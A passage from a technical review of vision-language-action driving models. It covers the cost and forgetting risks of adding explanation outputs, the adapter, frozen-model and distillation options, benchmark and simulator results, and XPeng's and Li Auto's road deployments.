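| Full fine-tuning | 3 billion | 48 GB | 2.5 hours | Yes |
| Low-rank adapters (LoRA) | 23 million | 6.4 GB | 1.7 hours | Yes, while the adapters are on |
| New text head on a frozen model | 135 million | 8.2 GB | 0.9 hours | No |
| Distillation into a small model | 500 million | 14 GB | 1.3 hours | Yes, it is a new model |
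| Separate explainer with adapters | 23 million | 6.4 GB | 1.7 hours | No |

The estimate in the distillation row is too low, because it covers only the scenes with explanations. The small model would also have to learn to drive, which takes far more data.

Published training runs take longer than the rule predicts. In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) turned a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model into a driving VLA on 64 H100s. Each run took about 15,000 GPU-hours for 300,000 steps of 128 examples, or roughly 1.4 seconds of GPU time per example. The rule gives at most 0.5 seconds, even if every example filled the model's limit of 16,384 tokens. At 1.4 seconds each, the developer's 100,000 scenes would take 39 GPU-hours, still a tiny fraction of the GPU time used to teach the model to drive.

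The explanations can cost more than the computing. If a person needs two minutes per scene and earns $20 an hour, 100,000 explanations cost about $67,000. If a language model writes them, using 4,000 tokens per scene at $1 per million tokens, they cost $400. (These prices are illustrative too.)

Researchers have moved towards automatic labelling, which is cheaper than human labelling. *Hint-AD* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had people explain 34,000 frames from nuScenes. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and no human labelling. Gemini named the manoeuvre from a camera image with the car's future path drawn on it, then used the car's speed and direction over time to add details such as a slight drift to the right. NVIDIA also offers Alpamayo 2 Super for automatic labelling, with reasons tied to marked objects in the image.

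Whether a person or a model writes these labels, they are after-the-fact justifications of recorded drives, and quite different factors may determine how the developer's model drives.

### What new training erases

In full fine-tuning, the developer updates all 3 billion parameters to train the model to output the explanations. This risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task degrades an old ability. Driving could get worse because both tasks use the same parameters and the loss on the explanations doesn't penalize driving errors.

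Most measurements of forgetting cover the reverse case, in which a vision-language model learned to act and lost some of its language ability. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports the most extreme result, which comes from robotics. After training only on robot movements, Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE's questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would score about 50%. A score near zero probably means that the model no longer gave usable answers, though it may still have recognised many of the objects.

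Forgetting in driving models is milder but still large. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, built a test from 1,000 unusual road scenes containing things like geese or a police officer. The model lists the objects worth noticing, and a language model judges whether it perceived each one clearly (1 point), vaguely (0.5) or not at all (0). The retention rate is

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{recall after fine-tuning}}{\text{recall before fine-tuning}}$$

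ReCogDrive's 8-billion-parameter version kept 74% of its base model's recall, while models trained on a single driving dataset kept between 31.5% and 53.5%. In one scene, the ReCogDrive model missed kerbs and rocks that its base model had recognised, and planned an unsafe path. Some of the lost recall may be due to shorter answers, since a model that has learned to answer briefly about driving will list fewer objects even if it still detects them.

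Reasoning can suffer as well. *AutoMoT* (2026) found that fine-tuning on driving data substantially improved planning but made high-level reasoning much worse. How much reasoning ability a model loses may depend on the reward used in reinforcement learning. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) compares driving VLAs with their own base models on questions about cause and effect. Two VLAs with the same 8-billion-parameter backbone differed by 9 percentage points on these questions. The paper attributes the whole gap to their rewards, because performance fell most where the reward tied the reasoning to familiar trajectories and least where it graded the answers separately. That is plausible, but separately developed models usually differ in more than their rewards.

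The developer's main worry is the opposite, that language training will harm the driving. Less evidence exists on this, and it is mixed. XPeng's first method of adding reasoning tokens quadrupled one of its forward errors. But SimLingo's driving score on Bench2Drive is 85.1, close to the 85.9 of SimLingo-BASE, a related model without language training.

A small model seemed to gain from language. *DRIFT* (Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues, 2026) trained a compact driving network with and without a first round of questions and answers about the scene. With the questions, its driving score rose from 95.45 to 95.94, not much more than the variation between runs, and collisions with pedestrians fell from seven to two. In one example, the network detected a crossing pedestrian clearly with the question training but barely without it. However, this network learned to answer questions before any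 of its driving training. The developer's model has already learned to drive, so adding language could degrade an ability it already has.

### Low-rank adapters

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the corrected matrix is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is a 4,096 × 16 matrix and $A$ is a 16 × 4,096 matrix. The number 16 is the rank of the adapter. $W$ has 16.8 million entries and the adapter has 131,072, so training changes only 0.78% as many numbers. This saves a lot of memory, because the frozen weights need no gradients, precise copies or running averages. It saves only about a third of the computing, because the error still has to travel back through every layer.

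Mao and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on driving questions in several ways to test whether such a small correction also causes little forgetting.

| Training | Recall of rare objects | Retention | Score on traffic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | | 28.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 23.6 | 64.3% | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 23.8 | 64.6% | 22.3 |
| Several adapters with a router | 29.0 | 79.0% | 41.0 |

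LoRA caused as much forgetting as full fine-tuning and gave worse results on the new task. Mao and colleagues did better with a set of adapters for different kinds of scene. A small network chooses among the adapters for each input, and learned prompts suited to the question are added before the input. This method kept 79% of the old recall and gave the highest score on traffic questions.

LoRA's most useful property for developers is that it can be undone. The original $W$ is still in memory, so the car can plan with the adapters off and get exactly the same trajectory as before the adapters were added. It can then run the model again with the adapters on to write the explanation. The second run adds time, and the explanation comes from a slightly different network than the trajectory. If the adapters stay on for both tasks, the driving can change, as it can with full fine-tuning.

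### Mixed data and blocked gradients

A common remedy for forgetting is to keep practising the old task. The developer would mix recorded drives into the training and minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the explanations count. An update that improves the text but harms the path now raises part of the loss.

*ADAPT* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained one network to both predict the car's controls and describe its actions, using about 29,000 annotated manoeuvres. Training took 13 hours on four V100s, an older data-centre processor. The explanations were better than those of a version trained on text alone. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues added 16 rounds of joint training on driving and commentary, and the driving score barely changed, from 95.94 to 95.97.

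Mixing doesn't always work. *TwinBrainVLA* also reports a test in which training on equal amounts of robot data and general questions about images did not prevent the loss of visual understanding. Mao and colleagues recommend diverse data against forgetting, but their own results are less clear. Full fine-tuning on their 15 sources kept 64.3% of the old recall, while ImpromptuVLA, fully fine-tuned from the same base model on eight sources, kept 68.4%. With the routed adapters, training on the 15 sources kept more, at 79% compared with 76% for the eight.

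Another remedy is to control which parts of the network learn from which loss. A new action expert starts with random weights, so its early gradients can disrupt the language model backbone. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a robotics paper, proposes blocking these gradients where the expert connects to the backbone. The expert still receives the backbone's features, but training it doesn't change them. Under this proposal, the backbone must also learn to predict actions itself, as tokens, because otherwise it would have no training signal for which features are useful for movement.

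Hancock and colleagues tested both parts of this advice in driving. They trained models with and without blocked gradients, and with and without action tokens, in three training orders. The route progress below comes from 827 AlpaSim scenes with five drives each. A trained classifier was used to check whether each written reason agreed with a reference.

| Trained first | Action tokens | Progress, blocked | Progress, not blocked | Correct reasons, blocked | Correct reasons, not blocked |
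|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | Yes | 0.600 | 0.703 | 64.7% | 64.9% |
| Both together | No | 0.425 | 0.601 | 56.6% | 63.5% |
| Language model | Yes | 0.648 | 0.646 | 63.9% | 63.5% |
| Language model | No | 0.555 | 0.587 | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Action expert | Yes | 0.597 | 0.625 | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| Action expert | No | 0.538 | 0.604 | 62.0% | 61.2% |

Blocking the gradients did not consistently improve the reasons, although it was meant to protect the language. The only large difference favored unblocked gradients, and it appeared when both parts trained together without action tokens. The car also made less progress with blocked gradients in five of the six comparisons.

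These results don't rule out a benefit in other conditions. About half of the training batches in every run were vision-language data, which may already have protected the models' language ability. The test covered driving reasons, not general knowledge, and Hancock and colleagues could run each combination only once.

The developer needs to protect the driving ability, so the gradients to block are those from the text. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues partly blocked them during their language stage by reducing the language model's gradients to a tenth before they reached the shared backbone. Blocking them completely amounts to freezing the driving model.

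### A text head on a frozen driving model

If the developer freezes every existing weight and trains only a new text generator, the car plans the same trajectories as before. Ding and colleagues did this with two end-to-end driving networks, UniAD and VAD. They trained the driving network, froze it, and then connected it to a frozen language model, LLaMA-2-7B, through adapters and a converter with 87 million trainable parameters in total. Ling and colleagues also kept SimLingo frozen when they trained the gate that controls when it writes.

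The text generator in Hint-AD receives the driving network's intermediate results, including the objects it has detected, their predicted movements and the planned path. During training, the generator has to report how many objects the network detected, where one of them is, how fast it is moving and where the car plans to go. The target answers come from the driving network, so if the network has missed a cyclist, the count treated as correct leaves the cyclist out. Ding and colleagues call these explanations "aligned", and call explanations that don't use the driving system's internal results "declarative".

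An aligned explanation is more useful after a crash because it can reveal that the network never detected a cyclist, but it doesn't establish why the car acted as it did. The network may have detected a pedestrian and slowed the car for a different reason. If the text generator has access to both the pedestrian and the plan, the generated text will probably give the pedestrian as the reason.

If the backbone is frozen, the text can only use information that the driving features contain. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that these features contain a lot of information about the scene. A language model with only 135 million parameters could use them to answer questions about the scene almost as well as SimLingo, whose language model has 500 million. But their network had also learned to identify objects and estimate depth, and its backbone had adapted slightly to the language task. A backbone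 trained only to output paths may have discarded details such as the colour of a car, which passengers might ask about but rarely affects the plan.

Freezing a network can reduce its performance when it has to learn something far from its original training. Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025), in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, adapted a general 11-billion-parameter model to drive. It succeeded in 95% of test episodes when they trained its upper layers and in 90% when they kept it frozen. This model was learning to drive with frozen language features, and the drop could be larger or smaller for one learning to explain with frozen driving features.

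### RT-VLA: a fast driving branch and a slower language branch

The developer could also train a new, smaller model that learns its driving from the old one. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *RT-VLA*, distilled SimLingo into a model with two branches that share a vision encoder. One branch plans the path, and the other has its own small language model for writing comments. The training had four steps:

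1. The driving branch learned to match the recorded paths, SimLingo's planned paths and SimLingo's internal features.
2. Huang and colleagues froze the driving branch.
3. The language branch learned to match written commentary and the probabilities that SimLingo gave to each next token.
4. The language branch then wrote its own comments, and SimLingo supplied the probabilities it would have given at each point. This trained the branch to continue from its own wording, including its mistakes.

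All of this took 48 GPU-hours on an A100. The model's driving score on Bench2Drive was 85.19, compared with 85.07 for SimLingo. Its comments, scored by a language model, received 50.9, compared with 51.8 for SimLingo's. The last step raised the comment score from 47.0 to 50.9 and left the driving score at 85.17, as expected with the driving branch frozen. Without SimLingo as its teacher, the same small model scored only 34.05 for driving.

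RT-VLA takes 34 milliseconds per frame when it only drives and 196 when it also writes text. Huang and colleagues measured 1,544 milliseconds for SimLingo, so RT-VLA is about 45 times as fast when it only drives. Most of that gain comes from not writing, since SimLingo-BASE, which doesn't write either, needs only 41 milliseconds. Some of it also comes from optimized software, which Aghajanzadeh and colleagues used to run SimLingo in 418 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer much less powerful than an A100.

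The car can drive without generating text. It stores its camera frames, and after a failure an engineer can pass the last few seconds to the language branch. Huang and colleagues show this for a car that left its route, one that ran a red light and one that hit the vehicle in front. For the collision, the language branch's comments described following the vehicle ahead and then slowing down on the approach, although the car didn't stop in time.

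That example also shows the method's weakness. The language branch learned from comments on good driving, and a good driver would slow down there, so the comment may describe what a driver should do while the cause of the crash lies in the other branch. Huang and colleagues report no test of whether the comments match what determined the path.

RT-VLA also had a teacher that could already explain its driving, which the developer lacks. A trajectory-only model can teach the driving branch, but the language branch would need labels or a different teacher. The resulting model may also fail on different roads from the old one, even if their average scores match.

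### Explainers that read the logs

The least intrusive option is a separate model that receives the logs and writes an explanation. The driving model doesn't change, and the explainer can be as large and slow as the developer likes.

Yamazaki, Zhang and colleagues at Nissan built an early version in *Explanation for Trajectory Planning using Multi-modal Large Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2024). They recorded 120 minutes of driving in Japan, along with the paths planned by a commercial driver-assistance device, and wrote a description and a reason for every frame by hand. One version of their explainer received only the camera image, and the others also received the planned path as a coloured line, with red for fast and green for slow.

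In one scene, the car was driving at a steady speed behind another vehicle. The image-only version wrote that the car was parked because the vehicle in front had stopped. The best version with the path correctly described the steady speed and gave the safe distance as the reason. In another scene, the car was slowing down because the traffic ahead had slowed, but every version with the path wrote that it was accelerating. Yamazaki and colleagues blame the single image, which doesn't show how other vehicles are moving. An explainer that reads logs therefore needs at least the planned path and several frames.

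Even with complete logs, an explainer that receives only the images and the planned path can give the wrong reason for a driving model's plan. For example, two models can plan the same path towards a crossing, one because a pedestrian is waiting and the other because the car was already slowing. The explainer will write the same text for both, so it will give the wrong reason for at least one of them, even though it describes the scene correctly.

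Text can agree closely with the driving without influencing it. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues trained a version of DRIFT in which the planner never received anything from the language model. The text still matched the planned speed 87.2% of the time, compared with 93.2% when the planner used the language model's output. Always giving the same answer would have matched 65.6% of the time. The text and the path agree so often because the language model and the planner both learned from the same expert driver.

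Patapati and colleagues review similar problems with heat maps meant to show which parts of an image influenced a network. Some of these maps hardly change when researchers replace the network's weights with random ones. Patapati and colleagues conclude that a model should produce its action and its explanation together, which they say would eliminate mismatches. The intervention tests on ORION contradict the claim about mismatches, because one system produced both the text and the path, yet the meaning of the text had no detectable effect on the path.

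A developer can check the explainer against the driving model. If the text gives the pedestrian as the reason, the developer can remove the pedestrian from the logged images and run the driving model again. If the path stays the same, the explanation is wrong. Each check takes only one extra run of the existing model, but the edited images have to look realistic enough not to affect the plan in other ways.

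### Testing the car again

Any option that changes the driving weights also weakens the earlier evidence about how the car drives. The retrained model may have the same average score but fail where the earlier model didn't. Hancock and colleagues found a related effect when they changed only how the gradients flowed. In some comparisons, leaving the gradients unblocked let the car make similar or better progress, but it caused more collisions.

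Showing that a rare failure has stayed rare takes many drives. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each drive, the chance of $n$ drives in a row without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. To be 95% confident that the model fails in fewer than one drive in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 drives without a single failure. As an illustration, if each lasts 30 seconds and one GPU simulates it at normal speed, that makes 250 GPU-hours, a hundred times the 2.5 hours for one pass of full fine-tuning. The 4,135 drives that Hancock and colleagues ran for each model could at best show a rate below about one in 1,400. Every further round of retraining would need the test again.

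With a frozen model or a separate explainer, the developer can instead replay stored scenes and check that every trajectory is unchanged. The earlier driving results then still apply, but a text generator in the car needs its own tests because it shares the computer with the planner. On the Jetson, adding DRIFT's language model raised memory use from 0.48 to 1.69 GiB, and running it on every frame raised the time per step from 35 to 172 milliseconds. An explainer that runs on a server after the drive avoids this problem.

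The explanations also need retesting. Patapati and colleagues note that explanations produced after the fact can lag behind updates to the driving model. If the developer improves the driving model but keeps the old explainer, its text may still sound right while describing how the previous version drove.

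## Simulator and benchmark results: how often the models fail

The best driving VLAs fail about a quarter of the short, deliberately difficult routes in Bench2Drive and about three quarters of the long routes in Longest6 v2. The best vision-action model does better on both tests.

### Current standings

BLUE, the version of SimLingo that writes only when a small gate network triggers it, has the highest success rate of any VLA on Bench2Drive, at 76.2%. TransFuser v6, a vision-action model that Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LEAD*, succeeded on 86.8% of the routes. Ling and colleagues leave it out of their comparison and call BLUE's result the state of the art. Most VLAs do much worse than both models. A survey, *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), lists driving scores between 65 and 79 for six other VLAs, compared with 90.6 for BLUE.

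The leading VLA on Longest6 v2 is the model from *CLEAR*, which was trained by imitation and then by closed-loop reinforcement learning. The leader on NAVSIM is a camera-only vision-action model from the carmaker Xiaomi. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that the model learned from a planner trained by reinforcement learning instead of from human driving.

| Benchmark | Leading VLA | Leading vision-action model | Reference driver |
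|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, success rate | 76.2% (BLUE) | 86.8% (TFv6) | 96.6% (simulator expert) |
| Longest6 v2, driving score | 39.9 (CLEAR) | 62 (TFv6) | 73 (simulator expert) |
| NAVSIM, first version | 92.1 (DualDriveVLA) | 95.3 (DriveZero) | 94.8 (human) |
| Waymo end-to-end, rater feedback score | 8.08 (DriveMA) | 8.04 (RAP) | 8.13 (human, validation scenes) |

The simulator expert is a rule-based program that reads other road users' exact positions from the simulator. DualDriveVLA's score of 92.1 is for the variant that always runs a vision-only network as well. *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, one of the newest VLAs, is close behind the leaders with 90.7 on NAVSIM and 7.91 on the Waymo test scenes.

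DriveZero's NAVSIM score is higher than the human score, but this doesn't mean it drives better than a person. The part of the model that ranks candidate paths learned from targets based on the same rule-based planner that NAVSIM uses for scoring. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from real scenes, DriveZero scored only 46.6 out of 100.

A top score evidently doesn't require a language model. But we can't tell from these rankings whether one helps, because the models differ in too many other ways. TFv6's best version uses LiDAR and radar, while BLUE has a single front camera. With cameras only, TFv6 succeeded on 79.5% of Bench2Drive routes, about seven routes more than BLUE, but it still had cameras all around the car.

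The drives that a model learns from also affect its score. Nearly all CARLA models imitate an automated expert, and every model at 70% or above in Ling and colleagues' comparison learned from the same one, PDM-Lite. Nguyen and colleagues modified PDM-Lite so that it no longer reacted to things the model's cameras couldn't capture. Retraining TFv6's predecessor on the new drives, without changing the model, raised its Longest6 v2 score from 22.5 to 34.1. This 11.6-point gain is almost as large as the 14-point gap between SimLingo and BLUE.

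### What a failure rate of one in four means

BLUE fails about 52 of the 220 routes, a success rate of 76.2%. The routes total about 33 kilometres, so it fails more than once per kilometre. Failures include running a red light or arriving too late, so this is not a crash rate. Each route also contains a staged emergency or conflict, unlike an ordinary 150 metres of road.

To estimate failures on real roads, a developer would need

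$$\text{failures per km} = \sum_{k=1}^{44} f_k\,p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the chance that the model fails in situation $k$, and $f_k$ is how often that situation occurs per kilometre. Bench2Drive estimates $p_k$ in simulation, from an average of five routes per situation, and provides no $f_k$. If a car met one such situation every 1,000 kilometres and failed 24% of the time, it would fail about every 4,200 kilometres. If it met one every 10 kilometres, it would fail about every 42.

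Even 220 routes without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate on such routes is below about 1.4%.

Scores on long routes are lower partly because the car has to get through many situations in a row. A Longest6 v2 route has 5 to 21 of them. If a model handles each one with probability 0.762 and the outcomes are independent, its chance of completing a route with $n$ situations without error is $0.762^n$, which is 26% for 5 situations and 0.3% for 21. The two benchmarks use different situations, so this estimate is rough, but it fits the results. CLEAR succeeded on 25% of the routes, and every model in its comparison that was trained by imitation alone failed all 36.

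CLEAR's lead over BLUE on Longest6 v2, 39.9 to 36, is doubtful. *CLEAR* reports that SimLingo scored 13 and completed 20% of the average route, while Ling and colleagues report a score of 22 and 70% completion. The two groups probably ran the test differently.

The driving score can also be higher for a car that stops partway along a route than for one that finishes it. A car that stops halfway without a violation gets 50 points, while one that finishes after hitting two vehicles gets 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

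### Which manoeuvres fail

Bench2Drive also groups its routes by skill. The figures below are success rates in per cent, from Ling and colleagues and *CLEAR*.

| Model | Merging | Overtaking | Emergency braking | Giving way | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLUE (VLA, one camera) | 61 | 80 | 93 | 50 | 85 |
| TakeVLA (VLA, one camera) | 64 | 64 | 92 | 50 | 85 |
| CLEAR (VLA, one camera) | 58 | 67 | 85 | 70 | 70 |
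| BevAD (vision-action, six cameras) | 72 | 74 | 76 | 77 | 75 |

BLUE fails about 7% of emergency-braking routes, nearly 40% of merging routes and half of the routes that require giving way. More cameras don't reliably help with giving way, since HiP-AD, another vision-action model, uses six and fails 60% of those routes.

The figures for giving way are also the least certain. Most published scores for this skill are multiples of ten, which suggests that the test has about ten routes. If a model succeeds on five of ten routes, its true success rate could be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

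Traffic interactions also appear to be a weakness in tests on reconstructions of real roads. Lao Siji, a vision-action model that Gao and colleagues entered in the 2026 AlpaSim challenge, scored an average of 0.96 out of 1 when following a lane in town or cruising on a motorway, but 0.72 in left turns. Nine of its ten front collisions in left turns were with crossing or oncoming traffic. In 31 of the 35 collisions where the timing could be compared, the car was ahead of the recorded human driver, typically by two seconds. The model may have been too ready to enter gaps that the human had let pass.

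### Results in AlpaSim

Lao Siji came third in the challenge, ahead of most entries built on large pre-trained models. Gao and colleagues made it from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, by training 5% of the parameters. Collecting the simulated drives and training the model took about 34 GPU-hours.

Lao Siji scored zero in about 35 (8%) of its developers' own 433 scenes. AutoVLA scored zero in 299 (69%), and the vision-action models UniAD and DrivoR did so in 349 and 217. These three had never trained in AlpaSim, so their failures reflect the unfamiliar images as well as their planning. Before its additional training, openpilot scored zero in 247 scenes. Training in the simulator therefore seems to matter more than whether a model uses language.

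Part of Lao Siji's result also comes from a hand-written rule that limits the car's speed according to the network's estimate of the vehicle ahead. Without the rule, at-fault front collisions rose from 15 to 76. The benchmark score therefore reflects the whole system, and a network without such a rule could do much worse.

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* compares several models on another 916 AlpaSim scenes. DriveWAM is a planner that also learned to predict future scenes.

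| Model | Close encounters, own fault | Close encounters, all | Off the road | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | 6% | 19% | 17% | 67% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11% | 37% | 16% | 59% |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0 | 11% | 41% | 12% | 48% |
| DriveWAM | 5% | 56% | 8% | 35% |

DriveWAM looks safest if one counts only its own faults, but it often stands still or moves only briefly. Vehicles behind it then run into it, which explains the 56%. Safety figures from this test mean little without the progress figure.

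### Why open-loop accuracy is a poor guide

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published open-loop results with driving scores on Bench2Drive. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If a low L2 error predicted good driving, the correlation would be close to −1.

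For seven models, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, but ranking the models in their table gives −0.14. UniAD had the lowest error of the seven, 0.73 metres, and the second-lowest driving score. With only seven models, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.79 to be statistically significant, so these results don't rule out a moderate relationship.

NAVSIM scores correlated much better, at 0.90 across eight models. Progress along the route was the best single predictor, at 0.83. Collision avoidance reached only 0.45, partly because all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. None of the eight is a VLA. The VLAs AutoVLA and ReCogDrive have nearly identical NAVSIM scores, 89.1 and 89.6, but succeed on 58% and 45% of Bench2Drive routes, respectively.

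One of the eight, SafeDrive, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to penalties for slow driving. That explanation is questionable, because they also write that the Bench2Drive protocol behind these scores leaves slow driving out of the driving score and reports it separately.

Closely related models show most clearly that lower open-loop error doesn't guarantee safer driving. On 700 recorded frames held out from training, Alpamayo 1.5's average error over five seconds was 1.06 metres, compared with 1.22 for the older Alpamayo-R1. In AlpaSim, however, the older model made more progress and had about half as many at-fault close encounters. Gao and colleagues trained an early version of Lao Siji for longer on human recordings. It had the lowest open-loop error of its group but also the largest increase in at-fault collisions and road departures.

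Small errors can have large consequences once they affect what happens next. Wang and colleagues give the example of a planner that drives slightly too slowly. Over NAVSIM's four seconds, this might reduce its progress by about 2%. On a longer drive, the car misses a green light, waits through the red and may run out of time. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway roadworks, notes that the trade-off between speed and caution also appears only in closed loop, because open-loop tests replay a recording that fixes the car's progress in advance.

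Open-loop error is more useful for comparing versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite research from Waymo in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures fell together as one family of models was scaled up with more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across different designs.

### Unfamiliar places and faulty inputs

Models evaluated on Bench2Drive and Longest6 v2 have usually trained in the same simulated towns. To measure how much this familiarity helps, Nguyen and colleagues tested TFv6 in Town13, on routes that average 12.4 kilometres and contain about 100 situations each. TFv6 completed 72% of the average route and scored 14.7 on a distance-adjusted version of the driving score when its training data included Town13, but only 40% and 4.0 when the data excluded it. TFv6 has the best CARLA results of any model discussed so far, so weaker models probably depend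 on familiar roads as well. Guan and colleagues report similar evidence from Fail2Drive, a benchmark that pairs ordinary scenes with altered ones. Strong models can perform much worse on the altered scenes.

Changes to the cameras are harder to judge from these results. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* shows plausible object boxes and maps from two camera arrangements not included in the model's perception training, but there were no correct labels to check them against. The camera-only TFv6 scored 43 on Longest6 v2, compared with 54 for the same network with LiDAR and radar. These two models were trained separately, so their scores don't show what happens when rain or dirt covers a lens during a drive, or when a sensor fails.

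When a VLA writes text before planning, errors in that text can also lead to bad plans. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, got stuck in CARLA because it kept describing obstacles that weren't there. The tests that revealed such errors don't measure how often describing nonexistent objects causes failures in normal driving.

### What simulators get wrong

Models trained on real camera images can perform poorly on CARLA's artificial ones, and skills learned in CARLA may not transfer to real streets. When Nguyen and colleagues added CARLA images to the training of a camera-only relative of TFv6, its NAVSIM score rose only from 85.4 to 86.4. They did not test whether the benefit extends to closed-loop driving on real roads.

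Simulated road users are a second weakness. The AlpaSim challenge replays recorded traffic, so if a car stops correctly but sets off a little late, a vehicle that would have braked in reality can hit it from behind. A reactive traffic model such as NVIDIA's helps only if its reactions are realistic. *DriveZero* reports that letting copies of the driving model control other vehicles during training brought little benefit on nuPlan, where simple rules control the traffic during testing. A benchmark with crude traffic therefore gives developers little reason to improve how their cars deal with people. Xiaomi nevertheless trains with copies of the model for real-world deployment, because it considers the interactions more natural.

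Scoring rules also omit some driving errors. The AlpaSim challenge scorer does not check whether cars obey traffic lights, so a car can run a red light without losing points as long as it doesn't hit anything.

Overlap between training and test data inflates some results. The standard set of 644 examples for NVIDIA's driving dataset overlaps with public training data. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* reports an average error over five seconds of 1.07 metres on that set and 1.23 metres on a set without the overlap, though the second set may also be harder. The model's reinforcement learning used the human ratings for the Waymo validation scenes. The model scored 8.45 on those scenes, higher than the human drivers' 8.13, but only 7.91 on the test scenes.

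Even tests that target rare events contain few of them. Bench2Drive covers 44 kinds of situation, all of which its designers anticipated. Reconstructed scenes come from recorded drives, few of which contain a serious crash.

### What simulation can do that roads can't

Simulation lets engineers repeat the same dangerous scene as often as they like and change one thing at a time. In AlpaSim, Gao and colleagues could switch off Lao Siji's speed rule, count the extra collisions and attribute them to the missing rule. Nobody could responsibly do this on public roads, where two versions of a model would also rarely encounter the same pedestrian at the same distance and speed.

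Some improvements from one simulator also carry over to others. After training in AlpaSim and on human recordings, Lao Siji scored 0.46 on HUGSIM, where it had not trained, compared with 0.18 for the original openpilot. Both simulators reconstruct real scenes, so this is weaker evidence than a road test, but the model evidently learned more than the peculiarities of AlpaSim.

Guan and colleagues recommend supporting any claim about driving with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic. A model that does badly on either test has a problem worth fixing before road testing. Passing both does not show how often the model would fail on real roads, because neither test presents situations with the same frequency as real driving.

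## Public-road records: deployments, crashes and investigations

Some cars on public roads run what their makers call a VLA. Most are in China, and most are Level 2 cars, which the driver must supervise. The carmakers XPeng and Li Auto sell such cars, and XPeng has begun carrying passengers in Guangzhou with nobody in the driver's seat. But the most detailed public crash data come from the United States and mainly concern Tesla and Waymo, which don't call their driving systems VLAs.

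### XPeng's cars and robotaxis

In May 2026 XPeng announced that its second-generation VLA had proved capable of Level 4 driving. XPeng based the claim on five months of road tests with a small fleet in Guangzhou, according to 新浪汽车's *小鹏:以小鹏GX为原型车的路测车队,已经充分验证第二代VLA具备实现L4 级的自动驾驶能力* (2026). In August the city let XPeng test on certain public roads with an empty driver's seat, while remote staff watched the cars and could take over. XPeng employees had already taken more than 2,000 test rides by then, according to 新浪汽车's *已实现L2至L4能力贯通！小鹏官宣进入主驾无人关键道路验证* (2026).

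XPeng then received approval for Level 4 "demonstration operations" across Guangzhou, initially for passengers with an invitation code (Monika, 2026, *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou*). On 25 November it announced passenger rides with nobody in the driver's seat. It plans to start offering such rides as a demonstration service in some areas by the end of 2026 (爱范儿, 2026, *Robotaxi 即将开启无人运营、机器人脱稿演讲，小鹏科技日迎来了自己的「奇点时刻」*).

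People may still be supervising these rides. Remote staff could take over during the August tests, and it is unclear from the November announcement whether an employee sits in another seat. In August, XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, gave 2027 as the target for carrying passengers without any safety officer, according to 第一财经's *何小鹏：目标在明年实现Robotaxi无安全员载客运营；组建BD团队加速物理AI商业化* (2026).

The approval allows XPeng to operate the cars but doesn't show how often they fail. XPeng is also the only source for the claim that the software is a VLA. The company kept that name after dropping the language step, so the name alone doesn't show that the system was developed from a pre-trained vision-language model.

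XPeng's robotaxi uses neither LiDAR nor high-definition maps, according to 快科技's *小鹏Robotaxi再放大招！终端市场定制车型YOYO01官宣* (2026). XPeng plans to add a second model, VLT, which will interpret complex scenes and plan tasks while the VLA turns perception into driving. This sounds much like a dual system and would differ from the system XPeng has tested so far.

XPeng uses the same technology for Level 2 assistance in the cars it sells. It planned to start sending a distilled version to some older cars in December 2026.

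### Li Auto, Wayve and Nvidia's customers

Li Auto began delivering what it calls its VLA Driver model in 2025 with the i8, an electric SUV. VLA Driver is also a Level 2 system, and again the description comes from the company.

The British company Wayve used the term "vision-language-action" for LINGO-2, a 2024 research model that commented on its own driving during tests on public roads. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, describes Wayve's commercial product, AI Driver, as built on an end-to-end foundation model with training data from more than 70 countries. That description would fit a vision-action model, which does not use language, equally well.

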